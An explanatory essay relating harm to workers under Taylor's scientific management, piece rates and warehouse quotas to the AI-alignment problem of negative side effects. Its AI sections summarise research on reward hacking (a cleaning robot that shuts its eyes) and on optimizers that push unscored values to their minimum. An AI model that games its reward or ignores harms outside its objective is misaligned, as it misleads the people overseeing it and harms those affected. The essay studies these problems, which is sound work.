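# Harm to workers as a side effect of narrow objectives: scientific management, piece rates, warehouse quotas and impact regularization

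## What does it mean for an optimizer to push harm onto people outside its objective?

An optimizer is any person, firm or program that searches for the action that scores highest on some quantity, called its objective. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on items picked per hour is an optimizer, and so is a program that assigns the picking tasks. If the objective counts only output, the optimizer may choose a pace that wears workers out. Their injuries are then a side effect, a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

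Critics have made this charge against scientific management, the early twentieth-century practice of timing factory jobs and prescribing how to do them. They have also made it against piece rates, which pay per unit instead of per hour, and modern warehouse quotas, which require workers to complete a set number of tasks per hour or risk discipline or dismissal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, found a similar problem in robots that break things while pursuing a goal. Some proposed impact regularization, which subtracts points from an agent's score for changing the world more than its task requires.

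### An invented warehouse

A small example helps to keep the terms apart. A manager sets a rate r, in items per worker per hour, anywhere from 200 to 400. Head office scores the manager on r. Yearly injuries per 100 workers follow the formula

5 + 2((r − 200)/100)²

These numbers are invented, and so is the shape of the curve. No warehouse's records lie behind them.

| Rate r (items an hour) | Injuries per 100 workers a year | Manager's score |
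|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 200 |
| 300 | 7 | 300 |
| 400 | 13 | 400 |

The score rises with every extra item, so even a manager who is neither malicious nor careless picks 400, the top of the range. Five of the 13 injuries at that rate would have happened at the slowest rate too, and speed accounts for the other eight. The first extra hundred items an hour adds two injuries and the second adds six, but this doesn't affect the choice because the score doesn't include injuries. If the effect of speed were ten times as strong, 400 items an hour would bring 85 injuries, and the manager would still pick 400.

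### Unmeasured, unpriced or accepted

The same 13 injuries could come about in three ways.

In one warehouse, nobody measures the harm to workers. Back trouble that builds up over years may appear after a worker has left, and then even a manager who wanted to act on it would have no figures to use.

A second warehouse carefully logs the harm as 13, but head office still scores the manager on r. The firm measures the harm but gives it no weight in the score, so better record-keeping would change nothing.

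In a third case, head office docks the manager ten points per injury. The scores at 200, 300 and 400 items an hour become 150, 230 and 270, and the manager picks 400 again, this time fully aware of the injuries. Strictly, the harm the manager accepts is no longer a side effect, because the objective now penalizes it. Anyone who objects has to argue that ten points is too little, or that nobody should trade injuries against output at all, and better measurement would not settle either argument.

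Whether a harm falls outside the objective also depends on whose objective we examine. A firm may pay for injuries through its insurance premiums but score its site managers on speed alone, so that injuries count in the firm's objective but not in that of the managers who set the pace. To classify a historical case, we therefore need to know what the firm recorded and who paid for what.

"Externality" is economists' older word for harm that a decision-maker does not pay for. The economist Pigou gave the classic description in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person, while providing a paid service to a second, incidentally helps or harms others, and nobody can collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the harm. His examples include factory smoke and, as the "crowning illustration", factory work by women just before and after childbirth, which he thought gravely injured their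 children's health.

In that illustration, the injured party is the child, who was not part of the contract. The mother did agree to the job, so the word "externality" fits harm to workers only imperfectly. Pigou held that the contracting parties cannot cure an externality by changing their contract, because the harm falls on someone else, so he looked to taxes and subsidies. A worker and an employer can change their contract by agreeing on a slower pace or on more money for the risk, though whether pay in fact rises with risk is an empirical question. Other writers use a broader definition. As summarized in Exploring Economics' *The Social Costs of Business Enterprise*, the economist K. William Kapp counted damage to workers' health among the costs that firms shift onto third persons or the public.

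Bargaining requires well-defined property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or one-sided information, according to Helbling's *Externalities* (2017), a primer for the International Monetary Fund. The last condition is not met if a picker has never seen the injury figures for 400 items an hour. Where bargaining does not work, the remedy that Helbling traces to Pigou is a tax equal to the harm done to others. Some harm would usually remain under a correct tax, but whoever caused it would pay for it. The standard economic view no longer counts that harm as a market failure, though many critics of fast work would not be satisfied with this outcome.

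### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five research problems about accidents, gave the side-effects problem its name and standard example in machine learning. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but a real room holds too many things that a robot might break, short out or scratch for anyone to list them all.

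"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An optimizer with such an objective will accept a major disruption elsewhere in return for a tiny gain on its task. The paper also argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a change that ignores their wishes is more likely to make things worse than better. The paper treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, so it sees no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

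Amodei and colleagues kept side effects apart from reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the designer meant. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. Carried over to the warehouse, a manager who inflates the count of items picked is hacking the reward. One who really does get 400 items an hour out of the staff, and hurts them in the process, has done exactly what head office asked and has produced a side effect. (If head office starts to dock points for injuries, a manager who discourages people from reporting them is back to reward hacking.)

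Better optimization would not prevent the damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, count an effect as a side effect only if it would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. The warehouse injuries meet that test because 400 is the optimum.

The warehouse needs pickers to ship anything, whereas the robot doesn't need the vase to move the box. Pickers' time and strength produce the output, but they also need that time and strength to lift carefully, rest and recover. Two theoretical results, one from economics and one from AI research, describe what happens when something rewarded and something unrewarded draw on the same supply.

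### How pay for one task draws effort from another

The economic result comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a worker, for a job with several parts, and can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. They also mention production workers on piece rates, who may make more units of lower quality or abuse shared machines.

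Write m for the attention a worker gives to the measured task and u for the attention given to the unmeasured one. The argument needs these assumptions:

- Pay is a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance, which tracks m with some random error.
- The worker's personal cost of effort, C(m + u), depends only on the total. This is the shared resource: attention to either task makes further attention to both more costly.
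- People do a certain amount of work willingly. Up to some total effort, more work costs them nothing at the margin.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so that with u = 0 the job is worth nothing to the employer.

If α is positive, each unit of attention to the measured task earns α, and the worker keeps adding attention until the added burden of another unit equals α. A unit of attention to the unmeasured task would then be just as burdensome and earn nothing, so the worker gives it none. Any positive α, however small, therefore leaves the employer with a worthless job. If α is zero, the worker still supplies the effort that comes willingly, does not care how to divide it, and so can divide it as the employer wishes. The employer then gets something of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract of this form is a flat wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They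 had in mind home builders, whose contracts seldom reward finishing on time, perhaps because such a reward would reduce courtesy and attention to detail.

That is the extreme case, in which effort on one task substitutes perfectly for effort on the other. More generally the best α is proportional to

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu)

where B_m and B_u are the employer's gains from a little more of each task, C_uu is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with more of it, and C_mu is how much work on the measured task adds to that marginal cost. If the tasks compete, C_mu is positive and the incentive should be weaker than the measured task alone would justify. It can even be right to make it negative. If the tasks help each other, C_mu is negative and the incentive should be stronger. So the result depends on competition for effort, and a measured task does not drain every unmeasured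 one.

Their supporting evidence concerns sales forces and restaurants, not injuries. Fast-food chains, for instance, typically gave managers of company-owned stores no explicit incentive pay based on profit or sales, while franchisees, who also own the long-run value of the store, kept at least 90% of sales. The theory predicts this kind of gap in incentives.

The model only partly supports treating the worker's body as one more machine that piece rates lead people to abuse. In the model, the employer wants the neglected task done, so a sensible employer protects it by weakening the piece-rate incentive. If the cost of a ruined back falls on the worker, the family or the public, it isn't counted in the employer's gains, and the employer has no such reason to weaken the incentive. The strain of work is also part of C, the worker's own cost, which the worker weighs against the pay. A person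 on piece rates who knew precisely what the pace would do, and could slow down at will, would be accepting the strain in return for the pay. The model needs a further assumption to produce harm that the worker has not accepted, such as strain that stays hidden or arrives late, or a quota that leaves no choice of pace short of losing the job.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the result to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which are scored. It cares partly about its designer's goals and partly about its score. The unscored dimensions always get the smallest weight relative to their true importance, and because the budget is fixed, the effort spent on them cannot exceed the ideal amount and generally falls short. That effort need not fall to zero, because the agent,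 like a manager with a conscience, still cares somewhat about what is not scored.

### How optimizing some of what people value drives down the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a powerful optimizer whose objective omits some of what people value. A state of the world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The attributes share a resource constraint because each uses up some of a limited supply, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot changes the world step by step to better meet its objective, until it has done as well as the constraint allows.

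Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If each attribute has a minimum of zero and starts at 5 (illustrative values, not theirs), the squares add up to the full 100 and utility is 20. An optimizer that counts only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to zero, so utility falls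 to about 14.1. But if the system is poorly run at the start, with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 1, the same optimization raises utility from 8 to about 14.1. They acknowledge that an unmentioned attribute at its minimum doesn't prove that people are worse off overall.

The second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee serious loss. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, that is, closed and bounded.) This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resource it uses, given some further conditions on the form of the utility and the constraint. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective has a low enough floor. When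 both conditions hold, fully optimizing any incomplete objective reduces utility to any given level, provided the floor is low enough for utility to fall that far.

For workers, whether the constraint binds and where the floor lies are empirical questions. If a firm moves heavy goods to waist height, pickers may work faster and hurt themselves less. The theorem applies only once the firm has used up such improvements and further speed requires less rest or care. Safety law, compensation claims and the difficulty of replacing people who quit set the floor by limiting how far a firm can run down its workers' health. That limit differs between a factory of 1910 and a warehouse today.

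The assumption that the optimizer never stops is the most artificial of these assumptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can typically repair the objective. In the paper's model, disaster under a fixed objective that scores outcomes comes from extraordinary competence. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and an optimizer held to the right level of capability does useful work. The paper is about catastrophe from very advanced AI, however, and warehouse injuries don't require such competence, since a manager can cause them by raising a quota.

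Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. People can revise the objective at regular intervals, which works in their model as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. Or the robot can keep every attribute the objective omits at its initial level, so that any gain on the objective is a true gain. They add that this is hard to require of a robot that has no list of those attributes. Limiting the optimizer's range, in the spirit of Marklund and colleagues, requires less knowledge. If a law forbade rates above 300 in the invented warehouse, the manager would pick 300 and injuries would fall from 13 to 7 per 100 workers, even though the score still wouldn't count them. But whoever wrote the law would have to know that 300 was the right limit.

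## What did scientific management maximize, and what did it cost workers?

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind scientific management, went to work in the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in 1878. The men there were on piece rates and had agreed among themselves how fast to do each job. Taylor recalled in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that they did about a third of a good day's work. They held back because management might cut the rate per piece if they showed how much they could produce. When Taylor became gang boss, he fought them for about three years, firing men, lowering rates and training newcomers, until many machines turned out twice as much. He told friends in the shop that in their place he would resist too, because they would end up working harder for the same wages.

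The agreed pace had limited how hard any foreman could push the workers. Taylor wanted managers to set the limit by measurement instead. He listed "Maximum output, in place of restricted output" among the elements of his system, but he also promised that no task would require a pace that injured a worker's health. His stated aim was therefore to maximize output subject to a limit on strain. How well that limit protected workers depends on how he determined it and which workers he tested it on.

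According to Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915), the system went by several names until October 1910, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis and a few of Taylor's followers chose "scientific management" for a hearing on railway freight rates. Brandeis argued at the hearing that the railways could raise wages and cut costs at the same time.

### From the stopwatch to the day's pay

Taylor's method began with time study. An observer split a job into small movements, timed each with a stopwatch, dropped the useless ones, and totaled the remaining times plus an allowance for breaks and delays.

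Some of the changes probably made work easier as well as faster, and improvements of this kind need not harm workers' health. Laborers at Bethlehem Steel, where Taylor was a consultant from 1898 to 1901, used to bring their own shovels, and the same shovel might hold 30 pounds of ore or less than 4 pounds of coal. Taylor found that a strong man moved the most in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel, so the company stocked eight to ten kinds to keep loads near that weight. Frank Gilbreth, an engineer who applied similar methods to bricklaying, built an adjustable scaffold that held the bricks at a convenient height, so bricklayers no longer had to bend down and straighten up about a thousand times a day. Gilbreth cut the movements per brick from 18 to 5, and Taylor reported that output rose from 120 to 350 bricks an hour.

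Taylor set his standards by the "first-class man", meaning someone physically suited to the job and willing to work hard at it. For his experiments on heavy labor, he picked two strong, steady laborers and paid them double wages. He warned them that he would fire either one who tried to deceive him by holding back.

The planning office then gave each worker a fixed daily task, usually in writing and at least a day ahead, stating what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. Workers who finished on time earned 30% to 100% more than ordinary wages. In the Bethlehem yard, each laborer picked up a slip every morning reporting on his work the day before. A yellow slip meant that he had missed the task and that only men who could do it would stay in the gang.

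Taylor preferred to pay for the task with a differential piece rate, which pays more for every piece if the worker finishes the whole task. In an example from his 1895 paper *A Piece-Rate System*, a worker who finishes the day's task of 20 pieces gets 15 cents a piece, and one who falls short gets 12 cents a piece.

| Pieces finished | Rate per piece | Day's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 cents | $2.16 |
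| 19 | 12 cents | $2.28 |
| 20 | 15 cents | $3.00 |

The nineteenth piece adds 12 cents to the day's pay and the twentieth adds 72. A worker who slows down because of a sore shoulder and finishes only 18 pieces loses 84 cents, more than a quarter of a full day's pay. An ordinary piece rate pays the same for every piece, but this one pays the most for the twentieth, when a nearly exhausted worker has to decide whether to keep going.

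Taylor saw that paying for quantity could damage whatever he did not pay for. Under the differential rate, a worker whose pieces had defects earned still less per piece. At a factory that made steel balls for bicycle bearings, he had a second group of inspectors recheck the first group's work without knowing whose it was, and the foreman slipped in lots with a known number of bad balls to test everyone. These were sensible ways to protect quality, which the employer wanted, from the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom later modeled. For the inspectors' health, Taylor relied on watching for nervousness and fatigue, and he described no comparable record of it.

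### The pig-iron gang at Bethlehem

Taylor's most famous example concerned men who carried slabs of pig iron, each about 92 pounds, up a plank and dropped them into railway cars. Bethlehem had some 80,000 tons to load. According to Taylor, a gang of about 75 men averaged 12½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds) each per day and were paid $1.15 a day. He calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. A laborer he called Schmidt agreed to try for $1.85 a day. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and, Taylor wrote, practically never failed to do so over the next three years.

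Each man's daily load rose from roughly 300 slabs to more than 1,150, or one every 31 seconds for ten hours. Output per man rose to 3.8 times its earlier level and pay to 1.6 times, so the cost of labor fell from 9.2 cents a ton to 3.9. Taylor anticipated the complaint that this was unfair. He answered that management, not Schmidt, had discovered the method, that the work tired Schmidt no more than a proper day's work tires any healthy laborer, and that most of the gain would reach the public through cheaper iron. He also thought that larger raises made many men work irregularly and become "extravagant".

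In *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked Taylor's story about Schmidt against the records and found that much of it was invented. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, calls it "largely apocryphal". The real Schmidt was Henry Noll, a volunteer fireman who could read and write. Taylor wrote that the ideal pig-iron handler resembled an ox, but Noll weighed 135 pounds, less than any other man in the records.

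Taylor's daily quota for loading iron was based on a short sprint and a guess. On March 13, 1899, as Snow recounts in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, Taylor's assistants James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle had ten fast workers load iron as quickly as they could. According to ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, the men filled one car in 14 minutes. At that speed, each would have loaded 75 tons in a day. The assistants took off 40% for rest and delays, which left 45 tons, but nobody explained why they chose 40%.

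The pay was also harsher than Taylor's account suggests. The company offered 3.75 cents a ton, so a man who loaded 45 tons earned about $1.69. He had to load nearly 31 tons to match the old wage of $1.15. A man who loaded 25 tons, double the old average, would have earned 94 cents, less than the old wage.

The ten men understood this quickly, and three days after the trial they refused to work by the ton. Taylor's assistants came back with orders to fire anyone who would not accept the new terms. The assistants then found seven other men, of whom five turned up on March 30 and three the next day. Only Noll lasted, although others joined later. He loaded about 45 tons a day, so the pace was possible for at least one man.

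### Rest for the worker or for the output

Taylor answered the charge of overwork with his rule for heavy labor, which limited how much of the day a worker spent under load. A first-class man could carry 92-pound slabs for at most 43% of the day, or 46-pound slabs for 58%. Below some weight the limit disappeared, because a man could hold the load all day without tiring.

The rule came out of three series of experiments over many years. Taylor had expected a man's fatigue to track the mechanical work he did, but it didn't. His colleague Carl Barth, a mathematician, plotted the data and found that time under load predicted fatigue better. A man standing still with a slab in his arms does no mechanical work, but his muscles stay tense and he tires about as fast as if he were walking. This discovery about strain led Taylor to prescribe more rest than workers might have taken on their own. Someone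 with a watch told Noll when to lift and when to sit down. Taylor thought that Noll, eager for the money, would otherwise have exhausted himself by eleven or twelve o'clock.

At Noll's quota, the rule allows about 13 seconds of carrying per slab and 18 seconds without a load. Those 18 seconds include the walk back down the plank with empty hands, so they aren't necessarily spent sitting down.

The bicycle-ball factory is better evidence for Taylor. Its inspectors, all women and girls, worked ten and a half hours a day at a job that needed constant attention. Taylor cut the day in steps to eight and a half hours, imposing the first cut even though the inspectors had voted unanimously against it. He kept the daily wage the same, and output rose after each cut. He then added four ten-minute breaks because the inspectors became nervous after about an hour and a half of continuous work.

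Every one of these measures also raised output. A manager who cared only about the tons loaded into railway cars would still have made Noll sit down before noon. Taylor gives no case in which he prescribed more rest even though it would have reduced output, so we can't tell whether the rule protected workers for their own sake. He did say that he was looking for a day's work that a man could do "year in and year out", but the third and most thorough series of experiments took only about three months. A man's tiredness at the end of a shift is a poor guide to whether his back or shoulder will give out after ten years.

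Taylor also wrote that he had "not the slightest difficulty" finding enough suitable men for the pig-iron gang. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the lower bound on these workers' health was low, since the company could replace a ruined laborer for little more than the cost of finding another.

The rule applied only to first-class men, and most of the gang did not qualify. Taylor estimated that only one man in eight could load 47½ tons a day. That would be about nine of the 75, though he also wrote that he had first picked out four who looked able to do it. He called sympathy for the other seven in eight "entirely wasted" because, he said, the company immediately gave almost all of them other jobs. That may be true, but he gave no figures on where they went or what they earned.

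Elsewhere Taylor was open about dismissals. Bricklayers who could not or would not reach the new speed had to be discharged. At the ball factory he tested inspectors for quick reactions and laid off many of the "most intelligent, hardest working, and most trustworthy" because they were too slow. Eventually 35 inspectors did the work of 120. In the Bethlehem yard, the number of laborers fell from between 400 and 600 to about 140, while the average load per man rose from 16 tons a day to 59. Part of that gain came from better tools and planning rather than harder work, and Snow judges that Taylor's reorganization of workplaces and accounts helped his clients far more than his control of workers did.

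Selection on this scale makes it hard to judge whether the work was harmful from the health of those who remained. If struggling workers leave or lose their jobs, the rest will look healthy even if the work is damaging. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. Taylor looked into the condition of the 140 yard laborers and reported that only two were said to be drinking men, that many were saving money and that they were the finest body of laborers he had ever seen, but he had selected them for their quality as laborers. His report on them does not mention injuries or the health of the hundreds who had gone.

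### Watertown and the stopwatch ban

Watertown Arsenal, an army factory near Boston, employed about 400 men, mostly to build carriages for coastal guns. They had an eight-hour day and paid leave, and General William Crozier, the head of army weapons production, expected them to value their jobs too much to strike. The arsenal went through two years of reorganization before time study reached the foundry, and workers in the machine shop did not protest against being timed, according to Westlander's (2020) Swedish essay on the strike, *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar*. In August 1911, Taylor's time-study specialist Dwight Merrick began timing work in the foundry.

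Merrick timed a molder named Hendry, who had twenty years of experience, and decided that a casting should take 24 minutes. At that speed Hendry would earn a bonus of a third of his day's wage. At 40 minutes he would earn only his ordinary wage, and he protested that even 40 was too little. A manager offered 50, the time Hendry had taken before. A workmate had secretly timed Hendry making the same casting and got 44 minutes, almost double Merrick's figure.

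Twenty-four molders signed a letter that called the stopwatch humiliating and "un-American in principle". When another experienced molder refused to let Merrick time him the next day, the arsenal dismissed him and the rest walked out. They returned after about a week. The strikers were not facing an immediate loss of pay, because under this scheme, unlike the differential rate, a slow worker kept his day wage.

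Most of the molders' complaints were about dignity and control. They disliked being watched by someone who did not know their trade, and they objected to how he set allowances for breaks. One man said the constant watching made him so nervous that he would not know what he was doing. The molders also said that the standard times ignored dangerous steps at which they had to slow down. This was a serious complaint in a foundry, where men pour molten metal, but it described a risk of injury rather than accidents that anyone had counted.

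Taylor had boasted that in thirty years his system had never caused a strike. When workers at Watertown struck, he blamed insufficient preparation there. He likewise held that if a man was overtired, someone had set the task wrongly. This defense has some merit, since many employers adopted the stopwatch and the bonus without the rest of the system, and Nelson writes that machine-shop owners often did so to raise output and weaken unions. But if every bad outcome is blamed on a failure to apply the system properly, no evidence can count against the system itself.

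The House of Representatives set up a special committee, which held hearings from October 1911 to February 1912. William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official, chaired it. Taylor testified for more than twelve hours. When Wilson asked how workers could protect themselves from management, Taylor answered that they could refuse to work at the set pace. In its report of March 1912, the committee gave what Drury calls "guarded approval" to some features of scientific management and condemned others. It also found the systems too new for anyone to determine their effect on workers' health and pay, and proposed no legislation.

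Taylor faced similar questions in April 1914 before the Commission on Industrial Relations, a federal body that investigated conflict between workers and employers. Its lawyer, William O. Thompson, asked who would decide the matter when a worker thought a task was too hard. Taylor said a "code of laws" would decide. Thompson replied that a code can't decide anything, and Taylor conceded that the worker had no say in choosing the investigator who drew up the code. People hired and paid by the employer therefore set the limit on strain.

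The commission sent Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to study the system in practice. He investigated 35 shops with one adviser from the management side and one from the unions. In *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), Hoxie reported that practice varied widely and that time study was far from an exact science. Someone had to choose which worker to time, how many readings to take and how much to add for fatigue, and each choice changed the task. The commission's final report, as Snow quotes it, found "no reasonable basis" for a range of claims about how well scientific management protected workers' health. This finding undercuts Taylor's promise of protection, but it doesn't establish how many people the system hurt.

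In March 1915, before Hoxie had published, Congress added conditions to the laws that funded the army and navy. The money could not be used to pay any manager who timed an employee's work with a stopwatch, or to pay bonuses on top of regular wages except as a reward for useful suggestions. Similar conditions remained in force until 1949, but they applied only to government work, so private factories could still use stopwatches and bonuses.

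### What anyone recorded about injuries

There is good evidence that Taylor's system raised the pace for many workers, took decisions away from them and removed those who fell behind. People can reasonably object to all of that even if nobody gets hurt. The evidence that the system physically injured workers is much weaker.

One of Taylor's assistants at Bethlehem wrote that most men who tried the pig-iron task "break down after two or three days". This is the most direct statement from anyone who was there, and it came from Taylor's own side. Some men apparently hurt themselves and had to stop. But "break down" could mean anything from sore hands to lasting damage, and no doctor followed the men afterward.

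By the early 1910s, critics were saying that Noll had died of overwork. An associate of Taylor's found him alive and driving a team of horses, and got a doctor to pronounce him healthy, for which Taylor sent $50. ExplorePAHistory calls the doctor "pliant". Snow reports that Noll had lost his house and his job to alcoholism a few years after the experiment, and suggests that exhaustion may have contributed. The doctor's verdict and Snow's suggestion are both weak evidence, and one man's life could not show whether Taylor's methods generally harmed workers.

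Company-wide records don't show whether Taylor's tasks injured workers. A federal *Report on Strike at Bethlehem Steel Works* from 1910 includes an accident record, but Taylor had left nine years earlier. The works normally employed about 8,300 people in many departments, and a total for all of them can't isolate the effect of one task on one gang. American states began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only in 1911. Before that, few employers had to count injuries consistently, and the counts that exist mostly cover sudden accidents such as burns, crushed hands and deaths. They would rarely have included musculoskeletal disorders, which are damage to muscles, tendons, joints or nerves that often builds up through repeated strain. The lack of recorded injuries from Taylor's tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks were safe.

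### Fatigue in the laboratory and the munitions factory

Other researchers were by then measuring what long and intense work did to people. Josephine Goldmark, a reformer who had helped Brandeis defend legal limits on women's working hours, collected much of the evidence in *Fatigue and Efficiency* (1912). She argued that fatigue is a physical process and accumulates if rest does not keep up with exertion. Her examples included the Zeiss optical works in Jena, Germany, which cut its workday from nine hours to eight in 1900. Its pieceworkers' hourly output rose by about 16%, so they produced roughly 3% more in the shorter day. In a chapter on scientific management, Goldmark welcomed its attention to rest but warned that employers could use the same methods to push workers too hard.

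During the First World War, British munitions factories lengthened their hours to meet demand, and in 1915 the government appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to study the results. One of its investigators, the physiologist H. M. Vernon, followed women who shaped aluminum fuse parts on lathes. As their actual working time fell from about 66 hours a week to about 46, their hourly output rose by more than half and their weekly output by about 9%. Growing skill may explain some of the rise, because the change took place over many months. The economist John Pencavel reanalyzed the committee's data in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015) and found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and then flattened. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

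Above that range, a manager who cared only about output should have sent everyone home earlier. Many kept the long hours because they had never measured what the extra time produced, and better measurement would have helped both the factory and its workers. Below about 49 hours, their interests conflicted because each additional hour still brought in a full hour's output, so any protection for workers had to come from someone who valued more than production.

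Vernon also found that women at one fuse factory had about two and a half times as many accidents when they worked twelve-hour days as they did after the factory switched to ten-hour days. Because they spent only a fifth more time at their machines on the longer days, their hourly accident rate was roughly twice as high. Men's accidents hardly changed, and the study doesn't establish why. The women's figures are still among the clearest signs from the period that long days injured workers as well as tiring them.

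In the United States, the physiologist Frederic Lee argued in *The Human Machine and Industrial Efficiency* (1918) that employers should base hours and pace on the study of the body. He also supervised Goldmark and Mary Hopkins's comparison of an eight-hour plant with a ten-hour plant, which the Public Health Service published in 1920. Output held fairly steady through the eight-hour day but declined toward the end of the ten-hour day. While workers were fresh, accidents rose and fell with the speed of production, because faster work meant more chances to get hurt. Late in the ten-hour day, output fell but accidents did not fall in step, which the investigators attributed to fatigue.

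The rests Taylor prescribed could reduce accidents caused by tired muscles and wandering attention, but they could do little about accidents caused by the faster pace. A well-rested man who lifts 1,150 slabs a day still has almost four times as many chances to drop one on his foot as a man who lifts 300.

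## Does paying by the piece injure workers?

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that when workers are paid well by the piece, they tend to overwork themselves and "to ruin their health and constitution in a few years". In his account, the employer offers a price per piece, and workers choose for themselves how hard to work.

Pieceworkers report more injuries than people on hourly pay, but the pay may not be the reason. People who don't mind danger may look for piecework. Employers also have to count output in order to pay for it, and if output is easiest to count in dangerous jobs, piece rates will be associated with injuries even if they don't cause them. Ideally, researchers would know how the same person would have fared in the same job on an hourly wage, and some studies come much closer to that than others.

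### A count of 31 studies

Johansson, Rask and Stenberg (2010) reviewed 31 studies published up to 2008, and 27 of them found that piece rates were bad for health. However, Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt point out in *Performance pay and employee health* (2022) that the reviewers don't seem to have considered whether each study had a proper comparison group. One study looked at construction accidents without any comparison group. Another compared textile workers, half of them on piece rates, with administrative staff, whose health would probably differ from that of textile workers however they were paid. Most of the studies came from a few industries, chiefly transport, textiles and forestry, and the reviewers did not estimate the overall size of the harm.

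This kind of count gives a poor comparison as much weight as a good one. If many of the studies share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't make the conclusion safer. Albæk and colleagues therefore planned a stricter review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews on social questions. They would accept only studies with a comparison group and combine the results into one estimate. In December 2025 the project's Danish page, Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt Nielsen's *Præstationsløn og medarbejder helbred* (2022), still had only the plan, and no finished review seems to have appeared since.

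### What European workers reported

*Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) tested Smith's remark on a much broader group of workers, using data on about 34,000 private-sector employees in 31 countries from the 2000 and 2005 European Working Conditions Surveys. About 13% of them were on piece rates or similar productivity payments. Of these, 14.4% said their work had affected their health through an injury, compared with 7.5% of the other employees.

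Part of that gap comes from differences in who does piecework. After allowing for age, sex, country, year and other kinds of performance pay, Bender and colleagues found that pieceworkers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be injured. The difference was 6.7 points for manual workers and 1.4 for everyone else, which makes sense, since a salesperson hurrying to earn a commission rarely has to lift anything. They then focused on manual workers and allowed for progressively more differences between jobs.

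| What the comparison allows for (manual workers) | Extra likelihood of injury on piece rates |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, country, year, other performance pay | 6.7 points |
| Also hours, years in the job, occupation and industry | 6.3 points |
| Also high-speed work and very long days | 5.5 points |
| Also monotonous and repetitive tasks | 5.2 points |
| Also nine hazards, such as heavy loads, noise and fumes | 5.7 points |

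The gap grew slightly in the last row. It should have shrunk a good deal if piece-rate workers were injured more only because their jobs were more dangerous. People who carried heavy loads or worked in tiring positions reported more injuries under either kind of pay. But a survey can't record every danger, since two workers may both say that they lift heavy loads when one has a far worse job.

Another check is to compare workers within a single occupation. American truck drivers do much the same work whether they are paid by the hour or by the mile. Bender and colleagues cite research by Monaco and Williams, which found that drivers paid by the hour had fewer accidents and broke fewer safety rules, even after allowing for miles driven, training and vehicle type. Other studies of trucking found similar results, though not all did.

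The results for speed are harder to explain. Manual workers who worked at high speed were 5.6 points more likely to report an injury, but controlling for speed and long days reduced the piece-rate gap only from 6.3 points to 5.5. If piece rates injure people by making them hurry, the gap should have fallen further. The survey's questions about speed may be too crude. Bender and colleagues also suggest that pieceworkers save time in ways the survey missed, by skipping breaks, machine maintenance or infirmary visits for minor complaints. A piece rate doesn't pay for any of these, so this would be the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with the worker's own safety as the neglected task.

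Several other results fit the idea that piece rates change how people work. The gap was about 6 points for injuries to muscles and the back but only about 3 for hearing and sight, which overwork is less likely to damage. Profit sharing and group bonuses, which reward individual speed much less, showed no reliable link with injury among manual workers. Bender and colleagues also found that piece rates added 8.1 points to the likelihood of injury for people who could set their own pace and choose the order of their tasks, against 4.2 points for workers with less control. Smith would have expected this difference, because workers who can't change their pace have less opportunity to respond to the price per piece.

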